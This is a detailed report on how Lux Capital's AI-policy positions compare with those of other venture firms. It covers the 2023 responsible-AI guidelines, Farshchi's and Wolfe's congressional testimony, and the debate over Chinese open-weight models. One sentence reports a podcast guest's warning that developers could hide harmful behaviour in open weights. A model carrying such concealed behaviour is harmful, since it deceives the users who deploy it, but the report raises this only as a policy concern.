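# Lux Capital's positions on AI policy compared with those of other venture firms

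## Lux Capital and the venture firms that argue over AI rules

Lux Capital is a New York venture capital firm that invests other people's money in young companies in return for shares. Josh Wolfe, Peter Hébert and Robert Paull founded it in 2000. Wolfe and Hébert still lead it, and Paull is a venture partner. The money comes from foundations, endowments and other investors, called limited partners, who receive a quarterly letter from Wolfe. Forty-four people at the firm manage $7 billion, according to its *Announcing Lux Ventures IX*.

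Lux made that announcement when it closed a $1.5 billion fund in January 2026, its largest so far. Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) reported that the firm plans to invest the money in companies in fields like breakthrough science and national security. Investors wanted to put in roughly $1 billion more than Lux would take, according to PE Insights' *Lux Capital banks $1.5bn to double down on defence and frontier science*.

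### What Lux owns

Six of Lux's investments matter most for AI policy, and two of those companies sell to the military. Anduril makes weapons, and Applied Intuition makes software for autonomous vehicles and has contracts with the Pentagon. Lux backed both at the seed stage, the first small round of outside money. By January 2026, investors had valued Anduril at $30.5 billion and Applied Intuition at $15 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Lux Capital lands $1.5 billion for its largest fund ever*.

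Hugging Face runs the site where developers share open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Lux was an early backer and in May 2022 led a $100 million round. Hugging Face marked the round by saying that "the direction of more responsible AI is through openly sharing models", along with datasets and training procedures, as quoted in MergerLinks' *Lux Capital led a $100m Series C funding round in Hugging Face* (2022).

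The other three build models or help others build them. Runway makes video-generation models, and Lux Capital's *Lux 8 + Infinite Potential* credits it with co-inventing Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, develops what Lux calls nature-inspired foundation models. Lux announced its investment in January 2024. MosaicML helped companies train their own models until Databricks, a data-software company, bought it in 2023 for $1.3 billion.

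So MosaicML is a former holding. The other five all appeared among the featured companies on Lux Capital's home page in June 2026, but the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy one of them, Hugging Face, for $12.9 billion (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). The sale has not closed, and the US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). In early December Nvidia was still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). If the sale closes, Lux will lose its most direct financial interest in the free circulation of model weights.

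Lux's home page features no developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, which fits what Wolfe said in 2023. *Lux Capital has a new $1.15 billion war chest* (Sraders, 2023) reported that he wanted to apply AI to biology, drug discovery and laboratory research, where a company with its own data would have an edge, rather than look for the next OpenAI. He also ruled out investing in Elon Musk's planned rival to OpenAI, which he attributed to "sour grapes". But the home page shows only selected companies, so it doesn't rule out a small stake in a frontier lab, one that makes the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

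### Why investors care about AI rules

A venture firm earns most of its return from the few companies that grow very large, so it loses money when something slows small companies down or tilts a market toward big ones. AI rules can do both. An audit that costs every developer the same amount is trivial for Google but a serious expense for a start-up with ten employees. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the investors' group behind the 2023 guidelines described below, made a similar point in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use* (Confino, 2023), saying that big companies have whole teams for responsible AI and early-stage companies don't.

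Rules also shift value between existing companies. If a law held developers responsible for whatever strangers did with downloaded weights, Hugging Face would suffer because developers would have less reason to post models there. The law would barely affect a lab with a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. If developers needed a government licence before building a large model, the biggest labs would have more paperwork, but the licence would also keep rivals out. Critics call this regulatory capture, which means bending rules to serve the firms they should restrain.

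Anduril holds government contracts, and so do two other Lux companies, the drone-boat maker Saildrone and the satellite company Astranis. For investors in such companies, "AI policy" includes what the Pentagon buys and from whom, and a firm can want light rules for software developers and a very active state in defence without contradicting itself.

Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at Lux, told Axios that Lux wants people to adopt the products it finances, and that they will do so when they feel some assurance. He thinks this requires investors "to be engaged with the government and the regulators" (*Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups*, 2023). In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol for Thousands of AI Portfolio*, he compared the situation to selling Model Ts a century ago, when a seller would want to know whether the cars could drive on public roads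 before paying for factories. On this view, uncertainty about the rules is itself a problem for investors, who might accept some regulation to remove it.

All of this gives firms motives, but motives are weak evidence of what a firm will say. Lux has invested in weapons and in open models, while other firms own shares in both open and closed developers. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* pointed out that investors who signal their values are also marketing themselves to founders, and that their incentives are more alike than their feuds suggest.

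### The firms on either side

Andreessen Horowitz, which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009, is among the loudest opponents of AI-specific regulation. It has invested in OpenAI and Mistral AI, a French developer of open-weight models. In June 2023 Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay attacking AI "doomers" (Gordon, 2023, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*). In October he published a manifesto with a list of bad ideas, which *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) called "a literal enemies list". The firm later helped defeat SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing for the largest models.

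Vinod Khosla's firm, Khosla Ventures, invested in OpenAI in 2019, years before ChatGPT, so it has a strong financial interest in a company whose leading models are closed. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Khosla posted that his firm wanted Altman back and would support whatever he did next.

Y Combinator is an accelerator that invests small sums in large batches of very young companies and coaches them for a few months. Altman ran it before he turned to OpenAI full time. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty to protect human* (2023) identifies it as one of the accelerators investing most actively in generative AI in 2023. Its companies are the kind least able to afford a compliance department.

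General Catalyst, like Lux, invests in both AI and defence, but it is far larger, with $25 billion in assets when The Information profiled its chief executive, Hemant Taneja. It led a €209 million round in Helsing, which supplies AI to European militaries. General Catalyst's Teresa Carlson told senators about that investment in December 2023 (*Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, 2023). She also said that the high cost of computing power favoured incumbents with "more protectionist incentives than accelerationist incentives", and asked the government to help lower that cost.

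### The November 2023 guidelines

Taneja and two former executives of the payments company Stripe had founded a nonprofit called Responsible Innovation Labs. In June 2022, General Catalyst (2022) listed Lux Capital and Khosla Ventures among the nonprofit's members. A year later the group set out to write a code of practice for AI start-ups and their investors. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* lists the drafters, who included the chief scientist of MosaicML, a policy analyst from Anthropic and the chief ethicist of Meta, but nobody from Lux. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the draft.

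The group launched the commitments in San Francisco on November 14, 2023. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo attended; her department had commented on the text but did not belong to the group. Thirty-five investors signed at the start, including General Catalyst, Mayfield, Bain Capital and Lux. By the following February, more than one hundred investors and others in the technology industry had signed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory*.

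The guidelines had five parts:

- get the whole company behind responsible AI, for instance through regular meetings of people from every department
- forecast risks and benefits, including a model's security, its biases and the data behind it
- audit and test products
- be open about how the AI works, for example by publishing a "model card" that describes each new version and its safety tests
- keep improving all of this as the product changes

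Sherry's *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI* explained that signers promised to encourage their companies to adopt the protocol and to consider it when deciding whether to invest. Only the second promise had much force, since a founder who needs money will answer an investor's questions. The standards were not binding, and InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* noted that investors and start-ups would have to enforce the standards themselves. None of the protocol's five parts called for a government licence or a ban on releasing model weights.

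GovTech's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* reported that Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not". He gave no reasons there, but others did. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.AI, objected to the part on testing, which asked companies to "ensure product safety". In remarks that PYMNTS collected, he called it "literally impossible" to ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and said that trying was likely to make things less safe. His first claim is hard to dispute. A company can test a medical chatbot against the questions that patients ask, but the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know what people will use it for. The protocol's advice to limit uses beyond the stated ones is hard to follow for the same reason, especially for open-weight developers, who can't recall a model that strangers have already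 downloaded.

Some founders cancelled meetings with investors who had signed, saying that such statements endangered open-source AI research and contributed to regulatory capture. One chief executive thanked the group for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Other critics doubted that investors were equipped to audit AI models, or thought the wording mostly protected the investors and their limited partners. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a newsletter item, criticized the vague definitions and the narrow approach to testing.

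Taneja replied the next day. He said open source was important, including for security, and promised to help founders of small companies be heard in Washington. He also insisted that internal governance differs from regulation.

The fear of capture had little basis in the text, a voluntary code for start-ups that didn't shut anyone out, but the critics had reason to worry about what might come next. One of the drafting group's stated goals was to "inform and build space for effective, evidence-based regulation", and two of the largest closed-model developers were helping with the draft. The signers disagreed about where the code would lead. "This is not regulation," said Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners, another firm that signed. In the same Venture Daily item, Farshchi said he expected that "the output of the community will be regulation", of a kind that would both secure safety and advance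 the technology.

### What counts as a firm's position

Lux supported the guidelines by signing them. They were a voluntary code on testing and transparency, so signing them doesn't mean that Lux supported licensing or that it opposed open weights, as some founders concluded at the time.

A partner's statement is weaker evidence of a firm's position than a statement made on the firm's behalf. Farshchi was explaining a decision that Lux had made, so his reasons for signing are probably close to the firm's. His forecast that regulation would follow is his own view unless Lux repeats it. Andreessen's two-word post, "Absolutely not", is also his own view, though the firm bears his name and its later conduct matches the post. Horowitz's statement a month later is better evidence of the firm's position, because he wrote on its behalf that it would donate to politicians who favoured technology and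 oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

Lux publishes a podcast as part of Riskgaming, its programme of policy simulations, but inviting guests to speak doesn't mean it endorses their opinions. Nor do the actions of former colleagues show what a firm believes. Daniel Gross, formerly of Y Combinator, helped draft the 2023 guidelines, but that doesn't mean Y Combinator supports them.

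A firm missing from a list of signers did not necessarily refuse to sign. Khosla Ventures belonged to Responsible Innovation Labs in 2022, but press reports of the launch don't name it among the signers. It may have refused, signed later, or never got round to signing. Amnesty International found that only three of twelve leading investors and accelerators mentioned a public commitment to responsible technology, but Lux was not one of the twelve.

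## Shahin Farshchi's 2023 testimony to Congress and Andreessen Horowitz's case that year

On June 22, 2023, five months before Lux signed the responsible-AI guidelines, Shahin Farshchi and four other witnesses testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees the National Science Foundation and NIST, the government's standards institute. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the transcript, and it also lists written answers that Farshchi sent afterwards, starting on page 97. The committee's charter for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the purpose as finding ways for the government to advance AI "in a trustworthy and beneficial manner". The committee directs research money, and witnesses before such committees tend to ask for it, which partly explains what Farshchi chose to talk about.

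Farshchi appeared as a general partner of Lux and described the firm's work, so his testimony is good evidence of Lux's position that year. The other witnesses included Clément Delangue, the head of Lux-backed Hugging Face, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a policy research nonprofit.

### Computing power and Standard Oil

Farshchi worried most that three companies owned the computers everyone else needed. His *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2023) put the cost of training the largest language models at over $100 million for developers like OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which had to rent the machines from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. He compared this concentration to Standard Oil's during the industrial revolution.

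In his spoken testimony, Farshchi said the concentration reinforced itself because start-ups that needed enormous computing power took money from the companies that had it. He said Google and Microsoft were investing on condition that start-ups spent the money only on the investor's own computers. The investor therefore gets its money back as revenue and keeps a share of the start-up. Lux had its own reason to dislike these deals, since a venture firm can offer founders money but cannot supply the computing power.

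The comparison with Standard Oil is loose. Standard Oil was a single company that refined about 90% of American oil at its height, whereas Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete with one another. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but Farshchi asked the government to help the big companies' rivals. He didn't ask for a breakup, or even for a ban on the tied investments he had described.

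The $100 million barrier also applied only to the most capable models. Farshchi praised MosaicML, then a Lux company, for building MPT-7B, which he called the most downloaded language model in history and which MosaicML said cost about $200,000 to train. Lux itself thought it was unclear whether big companies would dominate. In a 2023 essay in its *Thankful Holidays*, it wrote that power would concentrate in big technology companies if training cost billions, but that more efficient training would open the field to start-ups.

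### Andreessen's bootleggers

Marc Andreessen also feared a few dominant AI companies, but he expected regulation to create them. His June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists campaigned for such bans because they believed alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers profited from them because the bans removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists. He compared the bootleggers to heads of AI companies who would make more money if the government approved a handful of developers and kept out start-ups and open-source projects. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked a Senate panel for an agency to license the most powerful models.

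Andreessen had identified a plausible motive for supporting regulation, but that doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition didn't show whether alcohol was. The same suspicion applies to Andreessen, whose firm gains when its start-ups face fewer rules, and to Farshchi, whose firm gains when the government subsidizes small AI companies. It is more useful to ask whom a policy would burden. Licensing would burden newcomers most, so Andreessen's warning has some merit whatever Altman's motives were.

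Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, repeated the warning in a written statement to a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had convened on AI and "doomsday scenarios". In the statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (December 6, 2023), Casado ranked policies that let a few large corporations dictate AI's future "among the most dangerous risks for the American people". He and Farshchi worried about much the same companies, but Farshchi thought they would dominate if the government did nothing.

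### The National AI Research Resource

Farshchi's most specific request was that Congress authorize and fund the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, a proposed national pool of computing power and data for researchers who can't afford their own. A 2020 law had created a task force under the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to plan it. In January 2023 the task force published its plan, which would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

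That budget is about $430 million a year, enough for roughly four training runs at Farshchi's figure of $100 million each. The money could greatly help university laboratories that want to study models or train small ones, but it wouldn't let many of them compete with OpenAI.

Farshchi wanted NAIRR to be more than a facility for academics. He hoped it would help smaller cloud companies sell computing to start-ups, and "perhaps even" give computing directly to start-ups and researchers. In his written testimony, he asked for federal incentives for companies trying to compete with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He also wanted the government to give companies that build large models access to data it had collected.

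Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted the government could do this. Altman had told members that catching up in raw computing power might not be possible. Farshchi thought it was. He said the three companies had built their computers for their own needs and only later used them for AI, and that a chip designed for one job can outperform one designed for many. A facility built only to train language models could therefore catch up quickly. He compared such a facility to the specialized equipment the country built in the Second World War, but didn't say what it would cost.

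Farshchi also wanted the government to award more of its research grants the way the Pentagon does, by giving large sums to a few leading scientists. The National Science Foundation tends to spread its money more widely. His example was John Schulman, who had Pentagon funding before he co-founded OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT. He admitted that this approach was in tension with his wish to spread computing power widely, and he asked Congress to balance the two.

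Lux and Andreessen Horowitz disagreed most clearly about public money. Andreessen wrote in his essay that the government should neither obstruct nor assist AI start-ups. Casado asked for no spending in his statement.

Farshchi's request had some success. The National Science Foundation set up a NAIRR pilot, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology later discussed at a joint hearing on AI research. In September 2024, the committee approved nine AI bills, including some that would provide resources for research (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*).

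### Openness and secrecy

Farshchi urged Congress to be sceptical of companies that defended "a lack of transparency" by appealing to competition or safety. He didn't name any, but OpenAI had given those two reasons in March 2023 for withholding the size, training data and design of its model GPT-4. He didn't say whether by transparency he meant publishing test results, describing data or releasing the model itself, and he didn't propose requiring companies to disclose anything.

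Farshchi expressed his support for open source more clearly when the chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how civilian research helps defence. He answered that start-ups selling to the government could build on open technology that they would otherwise have to reinvent. He expected private investment in such companies to grow because investors had seen how much money others made from SpaceX and from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government.

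Delangue went further, telling the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China. His best evidence was that Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in an open paper in 2017, and most commercial AI companies had built on it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked how America could stay ahead if its competitors copied everything. Delangue replied that America had gained its lead through openness and was losing it as the field became less open. This is a good argument for publishing research but a weaker one for releasing a finished model. A foreign laboratory that downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which it would still have to pay if it had only read the paper.

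Matheny feared that people could use the largest models to develop cyber or biological weapons, or to spread disinformation on a massive scale. He recommended that the government require developers to test such models before publishing them, since nobody can take back a model once it is out. The tests would include red teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm. This requirement would delay some open releases and might stop a few, but it would not affect smaller models, which made up most of what developers shared on Hugging Face.

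Casado argued that openness makes AI safer because thousands of people can inspect open code for flaws, which may go unnoticed for a long time in a closed system. This is often true of ordinary software. But a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line, so outsiders mostly have to find flaws by testing the model. Even if the developer fixes a flaw, the copies people have already downloaded still have it.

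Casado also dismissed the complaint that nobody can explain how AI models reach their conclusions. To reassure senators about open models, he wrote that recent advances had "now solved this problem". That was wrong, because researchers in 2023 could explain only small parts of a language model's behaviour and couldn't fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer. Lofgren had been closer to the truth in June, when she said that even the creators of large models didn't fully understand them.

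### Licensing, training data and self-driving cars

Lofgren asked the witnesses to choose between licensing, in which a developer needs the government's permission, and registration, which would only let the government keep watch. She leaned towards registration because she doubted that Congress knew enough to write good licensing rules. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher at Harvard, answered that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting, though it might suit products that affect very many people.

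Matheny had already proposed something close to registration, under which companies would have to report very large computing clusters and training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the same threshold for its reporting rule that October.

Farshchi didn't choose, and he mentioned licensing and registration later in the hearing only as an example of uncertainty, before turning to training data. "It's still the wild west," he said, and companies didn't know whether training on certain datasets was illegal or unethical. If the government supplied data and told companies to use it, they would no longer have to guess. That would help a start-up that could manage with public records or scientific measurements. But developers train language models on enormous quantities of books and web pages, which the government doesn't own, and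 a federal dataset wouldn't settle whether developers owe the writers money.

Casado opposed licensing without hesitation, warning that calls for it would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" to push start-ups aside. Andreessen Horowitz later used the slogan "regulate use, not development" in its a16z podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. In June, Delangue had similarly asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, as it does with software.

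Farshchi came closest to endorsing regulation when Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, asked him about driverless buses. Farshchi compared self-driving cars to aircraft in the early twentieth century. He said it was too early to write the tests because engineers didn't yet know all the ways the cars could fail. Once they did, he said, auditors should hold the cars to a higher standard than human drivers. If people have an accident every 100,000 miles, a car should have to show that it can drive at least that far safely.

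A real audit would need more driving than this, about 300,000 miles without an accident, to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as those drivers. But the principle is sound, and it commits Farshchi to mandatory testing of one kind of AI. He didn't extend it to language models, where it would be harder to apply because a chatbot has no equivalent of accidents per mile.

### Regulation or subsidy

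Farshchi mostly asked for money or help: NAIRR, incentives for smaller cloud companies, larger grants for top scientists, and government data. Only two of his proposals might have constrained a company, and neither would have required much soon. Congress would ask harder questions about secrecy, and self-driving cars would eventually face audits. None of his proposals would have stopped OpenAI or anyone else from training or releasing a language model. He was therefore arguing for subsidy and competition, and people who cite his testimony as support for AI regulation overstate it. He wasn't hostile to regulators, though, and thanked the committee for giving companies "helpful guidance to manage risk".

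Lux's companies stood to gain from much of this. More public computing would mean more developers, many of whom would share their models on Hugging Face. Pressure for transparency would favour companies that already published their work. Fiddler AI, another Lux investment, sold tools for monitoring and explaining AI models, so it would benefit if customers had to explain what their models did. Applied Intuition sold software for testing self-driving cars, so compulsory audits would bring it business. Databricks announced its purchase of MosaicML four days after the hearing, which left MosaicML less time to benefit.

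Farshchi told the committee that all of these companies were Lux investments, so members could judge his interests. Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, shared his concern. She had complained in her opening statement that only large companies and the richest institutions had enough computing power and data.

Both firms appealed to competition with China but drew different conclusions from it. Farshchi wrote that the United States had to invest in computing power and share its data to stay ahead. Josh Wolfe testified about American technological leadership to a different House committee, and Lux Capital's *Never Again* reprints his testimony. Casado thought the main danger was that "overbearing regulations" could make America lose its lead in warfare and intelligence, and its influence over how the world uses AI. Strict rules don't necessarily favour China, which had strict rules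 of its own. Dewey Murdick, who ran a Georgetown University centre on technology and security, had told the House committee in June that Beijing was tightly restricting language models because it feared what they might generate. He advised members not to let fear of China deter them from oversight.

### Catastrophic risk

Farshchi said nothing at the hearing about AI causing a catastrophe. He came closest in his description of Fiddler AI, where he wrote that "alignment and safety issues" were becoming critical for companies that sell AI. His examples were business problems, such as bias and models that become less accurate over time. He may have had no view on larger dangers, or may have thought a hearing on innovation was the wrong place to discuss them.

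Casado blamed "AI doomerism" for spreading panic with "minimal or no data" and for drawing attention away from cybersecurity and consumer data protection. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but nobody can have data on a disaster that has never happened. The closest substitute is to test whether models can do dangerous things, as Matheny had proposed. Casado's complaint is thus a reason to run such tests, though he didn't call for them.

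Danny Crichton, who wrote Lux's newsletter and hosted its podcast, took a similar view when he responded to Biden's executive order in November 2023 with Lux Capital's *Reckless Regulators*. "Regulators want to kill the future of artificial intelligence," he began. He wanted as many people as possible to have open-source models, and everyone to have access to the best ones. He thought that AI posed no more existential risk than earlier supercomputers because it was "just supercomputers crunching numbers". Andreessen's essay had likewise described AI as mathematics and code that people control. Neither description shows that AI is safe, because the danger depends on what the calculations allow people or machines to do.

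Crichton wrote that terrorists don't need AI to invent worse diseases, because nature already produces terrible ones like Ebola. But few people have the skill to turn a natural disease into a weapon. Matheny's worry about misuse would hold if AI gave that skill to many more people, even if it never designed a new disease.

Two weeks later Crichton returned to the subject on Lux's podcast, then called "Securities", with Farshchi, the podcaster Brian McCullough and the technology journalist Matthew Lynley as guests. The episode, Lux Capital's *AI* (2023), came out on November 17, three days after the launch of the guidelines that Lux had signed. Crichton and his guests discussed the new government rules and whether open or closed models would win in the market. The firm promoted the episode in Lux Capital's *Thanks for all the fish, err, turkey* under the heading "Thanks for nothing, AI regulators".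 The heading matches what Crichton had written, but it isn't evidence that Farshchi agreed. Farshchi's forecast that same week, that the guidelines would lead to regulation, was much friendlier to regulators.

Wolfe took a position between the two in Lux Capital's *Techno Pragmatism*, a podcast from late 2023. He rejected calls for "just full speed ahead", which was roughly what Andreessen had demanded in his manifesto that October. Wolfe said progress needs restraint, but from "criticism and error correction" rather than regulation. He compared this restraint to the seat belts and mirrors in a car, though seat belts are an awkward example because federal law has required them in new American cars since 1968.

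## Chinese models and the dispute over open weights, 2023 to 2026

On July 26, 2023, a month after Farshchi's hearing, Josh Wolfe testified before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The committee had just begun investigating American venture firms that invested in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and quantum computing. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that 37% of the money Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2022 came from deals with at least one American investor.

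### Wolfe's advice on China

Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Wolfe whether Chinese industries that develop technology for the People's Liberation Army should have access to American capital. Wolfe answered "No," according to the committee's transcript, *Commanding Heights* (2023). He thought investors who had gone into China a decade earlier had reasonably expected technology to make the country freer, but he said anyone making new investments there was making "a massive mistake". He expected a loss of capital to slow China down but not stop it.

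In *Venture Capital CEO Tells House Committee He Agrees With Outbound Investment Restrictions*, the trade group Coalition for Prosperous America took this as support for legal limits, which is a fair reading of Wolfe's answer to Gallagher. But when another member asked whether Congress should rely on regulation or on incentives, Wolfe started with "a sense of moral admonishment" and then talked about the profits to be made in American defence technology, without describing any rule he wanted. Two weeks later President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum computing.

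Most of what Wolfe asked of Congress concerned science and immigration. He wanted steadier, longer-term research funding that favored young scientists. He told Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that he would not cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from which House Republicans wanted to take $3.8 billion. He recommended "stapling a visa or a green card" to serious advanced degrees if the graduates stayed in the country for a time. As a warning, he cited Morris Chang, who spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, felt he could rise no higher, and went to Taiwan, where he founded the chipmaker TSMC.

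No one asked Wolfe about model weights, but John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, came closest when he asked how to keep China from exploiting openly published American research. Wolfe replied that science progresses because people publish ideas and others criticize them, and "you don't want to stifle that". He was more worried about nuclear reactors than about AI, saying that China could build them cheaply for poorer countries and keep those countries dependent on it for fuel and maintenance for decades. Others soon made the same argument about cheap Chinese models.

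### DeepSeek and Hugging Face

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models and had apparently cost far less to build. On January 31 Wolfe called DeepSeek a "grave national security threat" on Bloomberg Television. He grouped it with the drone maker DJI and the video app TikTok, and said they "are not companies" but "arms of the government". Bloomberg's *Venture Capitalist Wolfe Calls for More Investment to Combat DeepSeek 'Threat'* (2025) reports that he wanted more money for young scientists and an immigration policy that brings the best technical minds to America and keeps them there. It does not report him calling for a ban.

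Lux was in an awkward position because anyone could download DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, a company Lux had invested in. If DeepSeek is an arm of the Chinese government, Hugging Face was helping that government distribute its product.

Separating DeepSeek's app from its weights can reduce the conflict. The app sends users' data to China, but a company that runs the weights on its own computers doesn't have to send anything. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) makes this point in defence of Chinese open models. The distinction doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Wolfe also complained that such companies erode American competitiveness, and free weights probably do that more effectively than an app.

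His remedies were a form of competition and would not have hurt Hugging Face, whereas a ban would have. But he had asked Congress for the same things in 2023, before Chinese open models alarmed Washington, so he probably didn't choose them to protect an investment. Their weakness is that they work slowly, since a young scientist who gets a grant in 2025 may produce nothing a company can use for years.

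### "Big or open"

Lux took up the subject again in *For America, is big or open best for AI models?*, an episode of its Riskgaming podcast recorded on April 1, 2025. "Big" referred to Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. The guest, Jared Dunnmon, had worked at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and had recently written about Chinese AI in *Foreign Affairs*.

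Dunnmon noticed that DeepSeek's documentation explained how to run its model on Huawei's chips. He feared that free, good-enough Chinese models would win users around the world and that later versions would favour Chinese chips, taking money away from Nvidia and TSMC. He also warned that a developer could hide harmful behaviour in open weights, since users who download them get the model but not the details of how it was made.

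Dunnmon wanted America to pursue both scale and openness in AI, but he worried that Stargate would use up money that open models needed. He thought $10 billion spent on open AI would achieve a lot. He proposed giving computing power to researchers who release their work, testing American and Chinese models systematically, and acting against AI that a state subsidizes to undercut competitors. He also suggested that American labs keep their best models closed for a time and answer each strong Chinese release with a slightly better open model. He wasn't sure this was achievable. It would require companies to give away something they could sell, on a schedule that Chinese labs would largely set.

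These were the guest's ideas. Laurence Pevsner, one of the two Lux hosts, mostly asked questions. The other host, Danny Crichton, said the United States had "lucked out" by not building its AI rules around three companies, because DeepSeek would then have done the country great harm. He seems to have reasoned that American licences would have restricted American labs but not a Chinese one. He was much less sure how much computing power the country should build. He said people at Lux discussed that every week and "the answer is we don't know".

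Crichton ended by suggesting that AI companies could tell the government when they launch a model or see strange requests, as banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, without waiting for approval. This is close to registration, and much friendlier to regulators than what he had written in 2023. But he was thinking aloud on a podcast, so the suggestion isn't necessarily Lux's policy.

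### Khosla's Manhattan Project

Vinod Khosla had been arguing against openness since at least March 2024. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly because it no longer shared its work, and Khosla defended the company online. Marc Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source", and Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) collects the posts.

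Khosla thinks that the country with the best AI will gain economic power, and with it political influence over the rest of the world. If an American lab publishes the weights of its best model, China gets them too. He objects only to open-sourcing the most advanced AI. In a Bloomberg interview about Musk's lawsuit, he called himself "a big fan of open source in almost all other areas", including less advanced AI (CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*).

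Andreessen responded by taking the comparison with the Manhattan Project literally. He said the project had security vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards, while OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that China was already downloading American labs' research every night, and concluded that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized". Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, explained this line as mockery. Andreessen added that every part of the argument was absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math".

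The joke contains a good argument, since a lab that can't keep its weights from spies gains little security by refusing to publish them. But a lab can improve poor security, while releasing weights is irreversible. Khosla gave roughly this answer. He agreed that the government should help protect the most advanced AI and should require that protection. He also said that nobody should slow such AI down, because enemy states were a much bigger danger. So Khosla favoured secrecy, but he agreed with Andreessen on the pace of development.

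That May, at the Hill & Valley Forum, a meeting on AI and defence in the US Capitol, Khosla urged the country to lock down its leading models from broader use, according to OODA Loop. In March 2026 he was still describing a "techno-economic war" with China and said he "mostly" agreed with President Trump on AI, though on little else (Gordon 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*).

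His argument had lost some force by then, because keeping American weights secret hinders China only while China can't build comparable models itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a very strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Wolfe had said something close to that about DeepSeek.

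### Andreessen Horowitz's plan

Andreessen Horowitz's worry shifted from American regulators to Chinese competitors. Anjney Midha, then a general partner, said in October 2025 that open-source AI was "China's game right now" and that this was a problem for America and its allies (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'*). He thought Western companies could still catch up.

The firm's fullest proposals came in April 2026, in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault 2026). The firm's website attributes such posts to their authors, but Ramaswamy and Perault lead its legal and AI policy work. They wrote that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. A study by the firm and OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, found that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025.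 The two figures don't conflict, because the 80% covers only developers who use open tools.

Ramaswamy and Perault want the government to promote open models in several ways:

- consider them fairly when agencies buy software
- release the government's own AI tools openly
- attach open-release conditions to research grants
- create a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give researchers and start-ups affordable computing power and data

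Andreessen had wanted the government neither to help nor to obstruct AI start-ups in 2023. The proposed institute would do much of what Farshchi had asked Congress for in June 2023, so the two firms' clearest disagreement had mostly disappeared.

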